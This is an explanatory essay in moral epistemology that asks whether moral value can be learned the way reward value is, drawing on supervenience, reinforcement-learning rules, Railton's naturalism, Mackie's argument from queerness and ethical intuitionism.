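# Can moral value be learned in the way reward value is, without a special moral faculty?

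## Value, reward learning and the idea of a moral faculty

Moral epistemology is the study of whether and how people come to know right from wrong. Many philosophers have held that this knowledge requires a special moral faculty, a capacity specifically for detecting or knowing moral features. Others think that people learn moral value with the abilities they already use to learn about causes, places and other minds. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2017) argues that such general learning does not require an innate moral faculty. Part of this view's appeal comes from a comparison with reward learning. Animals learn which places, foods and actions are good for them, and few people think this requires a separate sense of goodness.

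A child who touches a hot stove gets hurt and keeps away from it afterwards. When she hits her brother, he howls and her father scolds her, and after a few more such episodes she hits less. *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013) describes this second kind of lesson as ordinary learning, in which punishment, signs of distress and adults' warnings lead the child to attach a negative value to hitting and pushing. But the two lessons differ in whose pain is involved. The child learns to avoid the stove from her own pain, which is also what makes touching it bad for her. When she hits her brother, the pain is his, and she experiences only his howl and the scolding. She could conclude from these only that hitting gets her into trouble, which is true and useful to know but falls short of knowing that hitting is wrong.

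### Supervenience

Evaluative features are features such as being good or bad, right or wrong; moral features are one kind. Non-evaluative features, such as causing pain or happening by accident, can be described without saying whether anything is good or bad. Supervenience is the dependence of evaluative features on non-evaluative ones, such that two things cannot differ in their evaluative features without also differing in some non-evaluative feature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea with a bank manager who wrongfully embezzles a client's money. It seems impossible that another act could involve the same sum, the same method, the same trust placed in the manager by customers and the same consequences, and yet be right.

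Write N(x) for the complete list of x's non-evaluative features and E(x) for its evaluative features. Then supervenience is the condition that, for any x and y,

if N(x) = N(y), then E(x) = E(y).

It follows that evaluative features are a function of non-evaluative ones: E(x) = f(N(x)). For each list of non-evaluative features that some act has, f gives the moral standing of any act with that list. The condition guarantees that all such acts have the same standing, so it doesn't matter which one we pick. This function exists even if no one can write it down, but its existence doesn't settle whether a learner could recover it from a limited number of examples, which is disputed.

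The list N(x) has to be long. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) gives the example of a forger who copies El Greco's *A View of Toledo* down to the placement of every molecule. The copy has the same shapes and colours as the original but would sell for much less because El Greco did not paint it, so value here depends on history as well as on the canvas. Similarly, two blows may land with equal force when only one of them is an accident. If a child attends only to the movement of the arm, the child's list is too short and the formula fails. It is surprisingly hard to say in general which features belong on the list. If it contains only natural features, possible worlds with gods in them seem to provide counterexamples, but if it contains every feature, the thesis becomes trivial.

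The formula also has a weaker and a stronger reading, depending on which possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) x and y come from. Weak supervenience, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Supervenience* defines it, compares only individuals within the same world. It therefore allows both a "utilitarian" world, where acts are right whenever they maximise happiness, and a "Kantian" world, where acts are right whenever they satisfy Kant's categorical imperative, each with its own f. Strong supervenience also compares individuals across worlds, so it allows only one f for all of them.

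The difference matters to a learner because all her examples come from one world. Weak supervenience is enough to give those examples a consistent pattern, but it doesn't justify extending the pattern to cases that never happened. Much moral thinking is about such cases, for instance whether it would have been wrong to break a promise that one kept. Many philosophers accept the strong version because they find it incredible that basic moral truths could just happen to vary between worlds. Some disagree. Gideon Rosen, who calls supervenience the least controversial thesis in metaethics, rejects the strong version when the necessity in question is metaphysical.

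Neither version implies that evaluative features are identical to non-evaluative ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of a square, whose area cannot change unless the length of its sides changes, and vice versa, even though an area is not a length. Identity does imply supervenience, however. If goodness just is pleasantness, then two things cannot differ in goodness without differing in pleasantness.

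Reducibility is a separate matter. To reduce the evaluative to the non-evaluative is to show that it is nothing over and above the non-evaluative. Any reduction requires supervenience, but supervenience is not enough if reduction also demands identity, or a link that people could work out by reflection alone. The philosopher Frank Jackson argues that strong supervenience does establish identity. On his account, it pairs every evaluative feature with some non-evaluative one (possibly an enormously complicated one) that accompanies it in all possible worlds, and features that always go together in this way are the same feature. Critics have mostly attacked the last step, and the example of the square suggests why. A philosopher can thus accept supervenience and still hold that goodness is a feature of its own kind.

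Supervenience also needs an explanation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience* treats it as a pattern in which features vary together, and reports that philosophers now more often use "grounding" to name what makes one fact hold in virtue of another. The pattern alone places few limits on what morality could require. For example, it is compatible with a morality on which everyone ought always to do whatever one particular person wants.

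### Learning from reward

Reward value is the amount of reward that a learner expects from a situation or an action. The simplest account of how a learner acquires such expectations is a rule for revising them after each experience:

V ← V + α(r − V).

V is the reward the learner expects, r is the reward it receives, and the arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the prediction error. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error is added to V.

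Suppose that α = 0.2, that an action always brings a reward of 10, and that the learner at first expects nothing. The first reward produces an error of 10, and a fifth of that raises V from 0 to 2. Next time the error is 8, and V rises by 1.6 to 3.6. The third error is 6.4, which adds 1.28 and takes V to 4.88. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap, so V after n rewards is 10 × (1 − 0.8ⁿ): about 8.9 after ten and 9.9 after twenty. With a burn of −10 in place of the reward, the same figures come out negative. (A child who learns from a single burn has, in these terms, a learning rate close to 1.)

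Daw and Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, point out that the rule amounts to a running average. Rearranged, the new V is (1 − α) times the old V plus α times the latest reward, so the learner needs to store only V and not the past rewards themselves. Older rewards count for less. With α at 0.2, the latest reward has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. If the reward of 10 came only half the time, V would hover around 5.

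Pairing a cue with a reward is not enough for learning; the reward must also be surprising. If a dog has learned that a bell predicts food, and an experimenter then starts switching on a light together with the bell before feeding it, the dog will learn little about the light. A standard extension of the rule, due to the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, explains this by adding up the predictions of every cue present. Because the bell already fully predicts the food, the error is close to zero, and the dog has little left to learn from the light. This is a modest example of a learner working out which ordinary features of a situation carry value.

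There is good evidence that brains do something like this. In an experiment that Daw and Tobler describe, monkeys saw one of five images, each signalling a different probability of a liquid reward (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent). Dopamine neurons in the midbrain responded more strongly to the reward when it was less expected, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. Neurons that only registered reward would have responded equally each time it came. These findings don't explain what makes something a reward, because r is an input to the rule.

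### Model-free and model-based learning

The rule doesn't specify what the learner attaches value to. In model-free learning, she stores a value for each action based on its past results, but keeps no record of why it had those results. In model-based learning, she builds a model of what leads to what and works out an action's value from the outcomes the model predicts.

Cushman (2013), in *Action, Outcome, and Value*, uses a well-known experiment on rats to explain the contrast. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then takes it out, feeds it until it loses all interest in food, and puts it straight back. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because "press the lever" still has the high value it acquired during training and nothing connects that value to food. A model-based learner would reason from lever to food, find the food worthless and not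 press. Rats do this under other conditions, which suggests that they can learn in both ways. Looking up a stored value takes almost no computation but adapts slowly when the world changes. Searching a model adapts at once, but the search grows quickly with the number of options.

People's aversion to harm shows something similar to the rat's behaviour. Cushman cites a study in which participants performed pretend violence, such as shooting a person with a fake gun or striking a plastic baby doll against a table. Their peripheral blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made similar but harmless movements. They knew that nobody would be hurt, so the aversion seems to belong to the action itself. The result doesn't prove that the aversion is learned, though, because an inborn recoil from violent movements would look much the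 same. Crockett allows for both learned and inborn aversion. Alongside the two learning systems she posits a third, "Pavlovian" one, whose tendency to hold back from action when something bad seems about to happen is fixed like a reflex.

Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020) provide a closer parallel to the stove and the brother in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*. Their participants learned by trial and error to avoid painful electric shocks, in some blocks for themselves and in others for a stranger. They first chose one of two pictures, which usually led to one coloured zone but occasionally to another. A second choice, in whichever zone they reached, led to a shock or no shock. The occasional detours distinguish model-free from model-based learning. If a detour ends in a shock, a model-free learner abandons the picture she first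 chose, while a model-based learner sticks with it because it usually leads to a different zone.

The 36 participants in the analysis showed both kinds of learning whether the shock would go to themselves or to a stranger, but relied somewhat more on model-free learning for the stranger. On a scale where higher values mean more model-based choice, they averaged 0.55 for themselves and 0.45 for the stranger. So reward learning also operates when the harm falls on someone else. However, these were adults who already knew that shocks hurt and presumably already thought it bad to inflict them. They were learning which pictures led to shocks, whereas the child who hits her brother also has to learn that hitting hurts him and that it is bad to hurt him.

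### Mackie's charge

The best-known argument that moral knowledge would take more than ordinary learning comes from J. L. Mackie. In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), he argued that there are no objective values, and that people's moral judgments, which are meant to describe such values, are systematically false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Anti-Realism* describes two strands of his "argument from queerness". The first is that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else in the universe. The second is that people would need "some special faculty of moral perception or intuition" to be aware of them, and that this faculty would be utterly unlike the ways they know everything else.

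Mackie found objective values strange because anyone who knew that something was objectively good would know that they should pursue it and would also be moved to pursue it, whatever else they wanted. He held that none of the familiar ways of finding things out (sense perception, the testing of explanatory hypotheses, inference, logical construction, the analysis of concepts), alone or combined, could reveal such a feature. *Normativity, Realism, and Emotional Experience* offers a plausible reading of why perception could not. People perceive things that act causally on their senses, and a built-in demand to be pursued does not seem like something that could act on an eye or an ear.

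Mackie also raised a difficulty about supervenience. People say that an act is wrong because it is cruel. He denied that the concept of cruelty entails wrongness, and asked what this "because" could stand for and how anyone could know that it holds. These are questions more than an argument, but the learning view needs to answer them. It must explain how the child, who can see that her brother is in pain, gets from "this hurts him" to "this is wrong" using only her general abilities.

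*Normativity, Realism, and Emotional Experience* suggests a way to weaken Mackie's charge that moral facts would be too strange to be real. The facts may lie in the world while the motivation lies in the person who recognises them, whose sensibility is such that recognising them moves her. If so, a moral learner does not have to detect anything as exotic as Mackie supposed. The paper also notes that Mackie's argument may prove too much. Rules of logic also seem to make demands on people, and if such demands are too strange to be real, so is any demand to accept his conclusion.

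### Three meanings of "special faculty"

Mackie ran "perception or intuition" together, and later writers have used "moral faculty" for at least three different things.

One candidate for a moral faculty is rational insight, the power to grasp moral truths by thinking about them, much as people grasp truths of mathematics. Such knowledge is a priori, meaning that its justification does not rest on experience. Nick Zangwill's argument for this view, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, starts from the relation that troubled Mackie, in which an act is wrong because of its ordinary features. Zangwill holds that to know an act is wrong, one must know both those features and a principle connecting them with wrongness, and that only a priori reflection could supply the principle. The encyclopedia's reply is that a chess move is likewise a winning one because of its other features,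 and people learn the rules of chess by experience.

Another candidate for a moral faculty is moral perception, the capacity to see or feel that something is wrong in a particular situation. McGrath (2004), in *Moral knowledge by perception*, answers Mackie by arguing that if people have moral knowledge, they get at least some of it by perceiving. This need not involve an extra sense organ. *Normativity, Realism, and Emotional Experience* gives this role to the emotions, which are about the world, can fit it or fail to fit it, and also move people to act.

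In the third sense, a moral faculty is an innate mechanism that equips people for moral judgment before much learning from experience. Children master the open-ended grammar of their native language from what looks like too little evidence, and many linguists have inferred that they are born with a faculty for it. Defenders of a "universal moral grammar" make a similar argument about morality. Railton resists the inference, though he grants that every learner starts with some unlearned structure. The disagreement is about how much structure is unlearned and whether any of it is specifically moral.

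These meanings differ in whether the faculty has to give people access to moral truth. Insight and perception are supposed to do so, and a theory of either has to explain how. An innate mechanism might instead produce confident verdicts that are false. The psychologist Joshua Greene, for example, thinks that natural selection has given people quick emotional judgments that merely feel like perceptions of moral fact. So discovering an inborn moral mechanism would not by itself answer Mackie, who could use it to explain why people mistakenly believe in objective moral values.

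### The Switch and Footbridge cases

Moral intuitions are moral assessments that come without conscious reasoning and seem right to the person who has them. Much of the evidence about them involves two imaginary cases that go back to the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In Switch, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In Footbridge, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a person off a bridge into the trolley's path, where the body will stop it.

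A large majority approve of diverting the trolley in Switch, and only a small minority approve of pushing the victim in Footbridge, although each act kills one person and saves five. Cushman explains that the cases differ in at least two ways that affect people's judgments. The bystander in Footbridge uses bodily force on the victim, and the victim's death is a means of saving the five, whereas in Switch it is a side effect. In a variant that Crockett describes, the bystander flips a switch that drops a man through a trapdoor into the trolley's path, so his death is a means of saving the five, but nobody pushes him. People accept this more readily than pushing but less readily than diverting the trolley, so both differences seem to affect their judgments.

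Almost no one has learned about runaway trolleys by trial and error. A learning account therefore has to explain people's judgments about trolley cases through their experience of more ordinary harms, while a defender of an innate moral faculty can attribute those judgments to unlearned rules.

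## The case for learning moral value with general abilities

Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, has been developing the learning view since the 1980s. His answer to Mackie starts from naturalism about value, the view that evaluative facts consist in natural facts, which observation and science can discover. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) grants that causal contact with moral facts would be "intolerably odd" if they were unlike everything else. But if moral facts consist in natural facts, the ways people learn about them need not be odd.

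Railton also drops the feature of objective values that Mackie found strangest, that merely knowing of one would move people to pursue it. He discusses a character from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, the "sensible knave", who breaks his word whenever he would benefit. The knave can agree that this is unjust and ask "But what is that to me?" without misunderstanding justice or reasoning badly. On this view, people can know a moral fact without caring about it. A drawback is that some people may have no reason to do what is right, and Railton anticipates the complaint that his view doesn't make morality serious enough.

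### What is good for someone

In the podcast interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Railton traces value to what matters to creatures. Nothing matters to a rock, so a universe of rocks would contain nothing good or bad. Once there are creatures that need food or can feel pain, things can go better or worse for them, and that is enough for value to exist. Learning what is good for a creature then means learning what matters to it. Railton saw veterinarians do this with rats when he sat on a committee on animal research. They found that rats like company, exercise and building nests.

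What matters to someone can differ from what she wants. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him worse, while clear liquids would help. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", a version of Lonnie who knows everything about himself and his situation and makes no mistakes about means and ends. Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want clear liquids if he were in Lonnie's place. Clear liquids are in Lonnie's objective interest, and Railton holds that something is good for a person if it satisfies such an interest. Facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the liquids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus merely knows those facts.

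Lonnie can learn what is good for him without any of this theory. He drinks the milk and feels worse. Later he buys some 7-Up because he sees a familiar sign in a shop window, drinks several bottles, and wakes the next morning feeling much better. After more trips and bouts of the same trouble, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad and to dislike milk, though he may never find out that he was dehydrated.

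This is close to the reward learning of the previous section, but it adds an account of what the learner is learning about. Railton sets two requirements. The facts must be independent, meaning that they hold whatever anyone believes about them, and there must be feedback, meaning that dealing with them shapes what people think and do. Lonnie's case meets both, because the milk was bad for him even while he thought it would help, and drinking it made him feel worse.

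Railton doesn't claim that such feedback always works. People can go through life without noticing some of their most basic interests, and a culture can teach them to want things that harm them. He argues only that creatures would not have lasted long if they were no more likely to feel well when their needs were met than when they weren't. So far the argument concerns only what is good for a particular person, and he points out that a complete moral sceptic could accept all of it.

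### The argument in six steps

These ideas, together with Railton's later work on learning, suggest an argument that runs from supervenience to moral knowledge:

1. Non-evaluative features fix evaluative ones.
2. Learners interact with non-evaluative features: they perceive some, bring about others and feel the effects.
3. General learning can find higher-level patterns among the features that learners interact with.
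4. So learners can find patterns of value by general learning.
5. Moral value also depends on non-evaluative features, and general learning can represent these too.
6. So people can learn moral value without a special moral faculty.

The premises are all Railton's. He asserts supervenience in 1986 and again in the interview, where he derives it from the demand to treat similar cases similarly. The claim that learners interact with the relevant features is his feedback requirement. Two main themes of his 2017 article are that general learning finds higher-level patterns and that it can represent what matters morally. The intermediate conclusion, that value is learnable, generalises his remark about moral distinctions in the interview.

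The single argument is a reconstruction, and its conclusion is broader than Railton's own. In 2017 Railton argues against the need for an innate moral faculty, which leaves open whether rational insight or moral perception is needed. He rejects rational insight in the interview, where he disagrees with the philosophers Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, who think that people know basic moral truths a priori. But he presents this as a separate dispute about how people know things. He is also sometimes more tentative than the steps suggest. In the abstract of a talk, *Moral Learning as a Fundamental Cognitive Capacity*, he only asks whether general capacities for evaluative learning might underlie "much moral cognition".

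The inference that value is learnable needs the most support. Supervenience guarantees that there is a function from ordinary features to evaluative ones, but that function could have no pattern. Suppose someone tossed a coin once for every possible complete list of an act's ordinary features, and called an act "zog" if its list came up heads. Zogness would supervene on ordinary features, since any two acts with the same list would get the same label. But nobody could learn to recognise zog acts from examples, because the examples would give no clue about the next case. The argument therefore requires value to have a pattern that a learner could find. Railton's comparison with organisms is meant to make this plausible.

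### Organisms and physics

Organisms supervene on physics, meaning that if two worlds matched in every physical detail, the same things would be alive in both. Yet Railton denies that biology reduces to physics, because living things could be made of carbon or silicon, and no single physical arrangement corresponds to being an organism. Biologists still learn a great deal about organisms without a special sense for life. In the nineteenth century, some people thought matter needed an added vital spirit to be alive. Biochemistry made this spirit unnecessary, and Railton thinks a "value-vital" is equally unnecessary for value.

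Organisms are learnable because they show regularities of their own. Wherever things copy themselves with occasional mutations, and some copies do better than others, populations change in similar ways whatever the things are made of. Someone who had only a list of the positions and speeds of all the molecules would miss this. They would also miss good explanations, such as that a virus spread widely because it passes easily from person to person.

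Railton says in the Future of Life Institute interview that moral distinctions are like this too, and "that's why they're learnable". He has just described how nature is lawfully organised at the level of organisms, so the better reading is that moral distinctions are learnable because they too mark real patterns at their own level, even if no one can define them in terms of physics. Out of context, the remark could suggest that supervenience alone makes them learnable, which the zog example rules out.

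Railton offered a few moral patterns in 1986. One is that people tend to do better when their wants match their interests. For example, Tad, a second dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear liquids and recovers while Lonnie is still listless. Another is that societies that disregard the interests of some group tend to suffer unrest. These patterns are much looser than the laws of population biology, and Railton called his own historical sketches "sketchy, one-sided, simple-minded". The comparison with organisms shows that a feature can be irreducible and still learnable, but not that moral features are orderly enough to be learned.

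Railton's position in the interview is closer to his 1986 view than it seems. In 1986 he thought that moral properties might be reducible to natural ones, and in the interview he mainly calls moral concepts irreducible. He and Parfit agree that pain is bad because of what it is like, and that its ordinary features are enough to make it bad. They also agree that no description in purely natural terms means the same as "bad". The learning view is compatible with either position on reduction. As Railton pointed out in 1986, chemists didn't stop learning about valence (an atom's capacity to form bonds) when physicists explained it.

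### Learning which features matter

Rescorla and Wagner's version of the reward rule, applied to features of acts instead of bells and lights, shows how someone could pick up a pattern of this sort. Instead of storing a value for each act, the learner stores a weight w for each feature that acts can have. If a feature is present, x is 1; if it is absent, x is 0. To predict how good or bad an act will be, she adds up the weights of the features it has. Afterwards she adjusts each weight:

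w ← w + α(error)x.

The error is the prediction error, as before. Because of the x at the end, only the weights of features that were present change.

Suppose the learning rate α is 0.5 and all weights start at 0. A child hits her brother, which causes him distress, and she experiences the episode as −10. She had predicted 0, so the error is −10 and the weight on distress falls to −5. The next time, she predicts −5 and again experiences −10, so the error is −5 and the weight falls to −7.5. If she then thinks of pinching him, which she has never done, and can foresee that this will distress him too, she will rate it at −7.5 straight away. A learner who stored a separate value for each act would rate pinching at 0 and have to learn its value by doing it.

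This only works if she attends to the right feature. Suppose she was also shouting both times she hit him. Then after the first episode the weights on distress and on shouting would each be −5, which add up to −10. The second episode would not surprise her, so it would teach her nothing. She would now expect shouting to be bad even in a harmless game. One such game, experienced as 0, would produce an error of +5 and move the weight on shouting to −2.5. With enough experience of both kinds, that weight would approach 0 and the weight on distress would approach −10. So a child needs varied experience, not just a lot of it, to learn which features matter.

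A simple sum of weights cannot capture some moral distinctions. A deliberate blow is wrong, but an accidental one can cause just as much distress without being wrong. If distress had a weight of −10 and being an accident a weight of +10, the accidental blow would correctly score 0, but a harmless accident, such as dropping a cushion, would score +10, as if it were admirable. The learner needs to combine simpler features into a new one, such as "distress caused on purpose". Networks with many layers can learn such combinations from examples, and their success is part of why Railton thinks general learning can find abstract structure that people once attributed to inborn modules.

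The −10 is an input, like r in the simpler rule. It could come from the child's dismay at her brother's pain or only from her fear of a scolding.

### Six marks of a moral point of view

To learn something is to get it right, so a theory of moral learning might seem to need the correct moral theory before it can start. Railton tries to avoid this by listing six marks of a moral point of view that rival moral theories share. In the case of the child who hits her brother, they come to roughly this:

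- (i) Impartiality: she counts the blow as wrong whether she gives it or receives it.
- (ii) Generality: she applies the same grounds to people and acts she hasn't met before.
- (iii) Consistency: she treats like cases alike.
- (iv) Independence of authority: she would think it wrong even if an adult allowed it.
- (v) Guidance: her view affects how she thinks and acts.
- (vi) Harm and benefit: she cares about what happens to those affected for its own sake, and not just as a means to something else.

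Railton thinks that science has the first five marks as well. Scientists also aim to be impartial and to treat like cases alike, and their conclusions guide what they believe and do. Only the concern with harm and benefit is specific to morality. He says that every major tradition gives this concern some weight, but not that it is the whole of morality.

The six marks are not completely neutral, since someone who thinks that right and wrong simply are what God commands would reject one of them, independence of authority. In the interview, Railton gives the old reply that an all-powerful being could issue evil commands, so power and knowledge alone cannot make a command moral. A greater limitation is that people whose thinking has all six marks can still disagree, for example about whether it is right to push the man in Footbridge. A learner who acquires a point of view with these marks has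 learned to think morally, but it takes a further argument to show that her conclusions are true.

### Learning by societies

In 1986 Railton proposed that something is morally right if it would be rational to approve of it if one had full and vivid information and counted everyone's interests equally. He calls this rationality from a social point of view. It extends his account of what is good for one person to include the interests of everyone affected.

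Societies also get feedback. If a society neglects the interests of some group, that group's members are likely to become dissatisfied, even if they and everyone else believe that the society is just. Under favourable conditions, the dissatisfaction turns into pressure, which can bring about norms that take more interests into account. Railton's examples include rebellions against feudal estates and campaigns for the vote and for collective bargaining. He concludes that people can, with qualifications, treat history as something like experimental evidence about how to live together.

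The account predicts that moral learning should come early for assault and robbery. Almost anyone can attack or rob almost anyone else, so everyone has reason to want rules against both, and such rules are widespread. Learning should come later for slavery and caste, because great inequalities of power let the powerful ignore the feedback. Railton acknowledges that plantation slavery in the New World arose late in history and lasted for hundreds of years.

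This is also where the social mechanism looks weakest as a source of moral knowledge. Through it, a society learns to respect groups that can make trouble. Railton notes that children and future generations can't mobilise at all, and that their protection depends on other people coming to count those groups' interests among their own. So he needs to explain how a person comes to consider other people's interests when nobody is forcing her to, which his later work tries to do.

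### From maps of space to maps of people

Railton reviews evidence that rats represent a maze in two ways. They represent where food is in relation to themselves, for instance "ahead and to the left", and they also represent the maze as a map would, with the food in one corner and no privileged point of view. The map is useful because it still works when the rat starts from somewhere else. When rats rest after exploring a maze, their brains repeat the activity that accompanied their movements, and also produce activity for routes they never took, including short cuts. General abilities that serve foraging thus give rats a representation that does not centre on their own position.

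Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, extends the idea to social life. He cites the "Good Regulator Theorem" from control theory, according to which ideally effective and efficient control of a system requires a model of that system. An infant depends on other people for nearly everything, so she badly needs to know what they will do, and people are the most important things for her to model.

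A child may begin by assuming that others see and want what she does. If she expects her brother to be pleased when she takes his toy, because she is pleased, his howl will surprise her. She will predict him better if she represents what he wants and how bad losing the toy is for him. As she corrects such errors, she moves towards an impartial representation of benefits and harms, one that isn't centred on her own position. Railton calls such representations "non-perspectival".

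A child can benefit from looking beyond her own position, even when that position is comfortable. Railton imagines an adult who plays favourites and currently favours the child. To her the adult simply seems nice, but it is useful for her to learn that this adult plays favourites, because favourites change. Infants seem to judge adults partly by how those adults treat others, though researchers dispute how much of this is learned.

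Railton argues that a child's model of other people, if it is good enough to predict them, will have most of the features of a moral point of view. It corrects for the child's own perspective, generalises, treats like cases alike and isn't just a copy of what adults tell her. It also represents harms as the people harmed experience them. He adds that evolution might have favoured such models even among people who lived in small groups, because hunter-gatherers often marry outside their band or move to another. They then have to judge strangers by general traits such as trustworthiness.

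All this makes it plausible that general learning produces impartial representations, but it does not show that general learning produces impartial concern. A swindler needs an excellent model of his victim's hopes and fears, and a torturer needs to know exactly what hurts, but neither gives any weight to the victim's interests. Railton recognises this gap and asks for separate evidence that these representations move children to act for other people's sake, as marks (v) and (vi) require, and not merely because the information is useful.

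### Hume and sympathy

Railton presents Hume as the forerunner of the learning view and finds the outline of an answer in his work. On his reading of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, beliefs about causes and beliefs about morality raise the same problem, because people experience only particular, passing episodes but form general beliefs that go far beyond them. For example, a child who burns her hand on one stove becomes wary of stoves in general.

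Innate ideas would not solve this problem. They can be false, and an infant born with a rule against harming people would still have to recognize which of the movements and noises around her were cases of harm. If she needed a second innate rule to apply the first, she would need a third to apply the second, and so on without end. Hume's solution was that the mind spontaneously extends past patterns to new cases and corrects itself when its expectations fail. Railton sees modern versions of this in learning from prediction errors and in Bayesian updating, in which a learner revises the probabilities she assigns to hypotheses as evidence comes in. He calls the result "Hume 2.0".

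Hume explained morality by adding sympathy, the capacity to imagine what it is like to be in someone else's position. Sympathy makes other people's suffering vivid, so people come to approve of what does good generally, not only what benefits themselves. This gives the child a reason to care about what she learns from her model. She can use much the same ability to imagine her own future pain, so Railton doesn't regard sympathy as a special moral faculty.

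The case depends heavily on what sympathy is. If her brother's crying upsets the child and she just wants to stop being upset, she could leave the room instead of helping him. Her motive would be selfish, and mark (vi) would be missing. Railton attributes a view like this to Kant, who for that reason didn't think sympathy morally relevant. On Hume's view, she is concerned about her brother's pain itself. Hume argued that people feel satisfied when they relieve someone's suffering because they already wanted to relieve it. Railton sides with Hume and cites evidence that infants gradually turn from their own upset towards the person in distress, though he admits that the mechanisms behind such early concern are unknown. Hume's account would explain how children come to care impartially, but it leaves open how much of the caring they have to learn.

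### What the learner starts with

Railton grants every learner some unlearned structure, including starting assumptions, or "priors", that experience can then correct. The most basic is trust in one's own senses and memory. An infant can't first check whether her eyes are reliable, because she would have to use her eyes or another unchecked faculty.

Trust in other people works similarly. An infant who trusted no one until they had proved trustworthy would miss the experiences that could teach her whom to trust. Railton compares an infant's initial trust to the strategy of a player in a repeated game who cooperates on the first turn and then adjusts to what the other player does. He reports that by their second year, infants will try to help a stranger finish a task without being promised a reward, and he takes this to be part of the same general readiness to cooperate.

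In the Future of Life Institute interview, he also considers the objection that a moral learner must already assume that pain is bad and that mutually beneficial dealings are good. He accepts that such assumptions are needed, but replies that all learning requires priors, and that a learner is rational because she goes on to revise them in light of experience and argument.

This reply works better for some starting assumptions than for others. If a child trusts an adult who tells her the wrong place to look for a toy, she looks there, finds nothing and trusts the adult a little less. It is harder to say what experience would correct the assumption that other people's pain is bad. A child who lacked it could learn to predict her brother's howls perfectly without any prediction error leading her to care about his pain. Railton can reply that she needs no moral assumption to find her own pain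 bad, and that by representing the situation impartially she can see that his pain is like hers. But he still needs the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which is one of the marks of morality he set out to explain. The learner may have good reason to accept this principle, but predictive success alone doesn't seem to give her that reason.

### Intuitions as learned knowledge

Much of what people know about right and wrong comes to them as intuition, so an account of moral learning should explain intuition too. In *The affective dog and its rational tale*, Railton (2014) argues that the affective system, the part of the mind responsible for feelings, is a flexible learning system. It builds and revises an "evaluative landscape", a representation of how good or bad various possibilities are, and uses it to guide action. This differs from a common view in psychology, which attributes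 moral intuitions to fast and rigid emotional reactions.

He compares moral intuitions to a native speaker's sense that a sentence sounds odd. She may be quite sure it does without knowing why, because she can't inspect the knowledge of the language she is using. If moral knowledge is similar, people could have learned a great deal about right and wrong without being able to state any principles, and their intuitions would seem to come from nowhere. This would explain why some philosophers have taken intuitions for rational insights into self-evident truths.

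*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* groups Railton with James Woodward and John Allman, who also hold that moral intuitions come from sophisticated learning systems. The article accepts this claim but denies that it entitles philosophers to rely on their intuitions without giving reasons to trust them. Greene (2017) similarly warns that some intuitions may reflect the computational limits of the system that learned them.

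Railton explains people's judgments about the trolley cases by appealing to what they have learned about what others are like and whom they can trust. He suggests that when people imagine someone pushing a man off a bridge, they use this knowledge to judge what sort of person would do that. Similarly, a native speaker can tell that a sentence is odd even if nobody has said it before. Railton tried to test his idea informally with classroom polls.

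## The case for rational insight into moral truths

Railton thinks people's moral intuitions are a product of learning. Ethical intuitionists think some of these intuitions are insights. In their view, anyone who thinks clearly about certain moral claims can see that they are true, without needing observations to confirm them. Richard Price defended this view in the eighteenth century against Hume and others who traced morality to feeling. According to Bedke's *Intuitionism in Ethics* (2026), Price held that people grasp right and wrong with the understanding, the power they use to discern the nature of things. Price thought feelings of approval may follow, but that people approve of an act because they see that it is right.

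### Sidgwick, Moore and Ross

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick warned that people easily mistake impulses, vague sentiments and familiar opinions for insights, so he set four tests. The claim must be clear and precise, it must still seem self-evident after careful reflection, it must be consistent with the other claims that pass, and other people, or at least the experts, must not deny it. He thought two claims did well. One is that nobody's good matters more than anyone else's, and the other is that a rational person is bound to aim at good in general and not just at some part of it. Together with further claims about what is good, these led him to a form of utilitarianism.

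G. E. Moore was equally cautious in 1903. He held that people can grasp a false claim in any way that they can grasp a true one, so an intuition is not guaranteed to be right.

W. D. Ross (1930) rejected the idea that the only basic duty is to produce good. An ordinary person asked why he should keep a promise will answer that he promised, not that keeping it will produce the most good. Ross listed seven basic duties: to keep promises, make up for wrongs, show gratitude, be just, do good, improve oneself and avoid harming others. Each counts for or against an act, but other duties can outweigh it. He thought the duties were self-evident but their relative weights were not, so someone who has promised to help a friend move house, but could do slightly more good elsewhere, has to judge which duty matters more.

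Sidgwick and Ross both relied on careful reflection but reached incompatible theories, and their successors still disagree. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick's position in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), while Robert Audi develops Ross's.

### What self-evidence means

Audi defines a self-evident proposition as a truth that a person is justified in believing if she understands it adequately, and that she knows if she believes it on the basis of that understanding. John Locke had said that whoever understands such a proposition assents to it. Audi makes the weaker claim that understanding justifies belief but doesn't compel it. In *Intuition, Self-Evidence, and Understanding*, Stratton-Lake (2016) counts this as progress.

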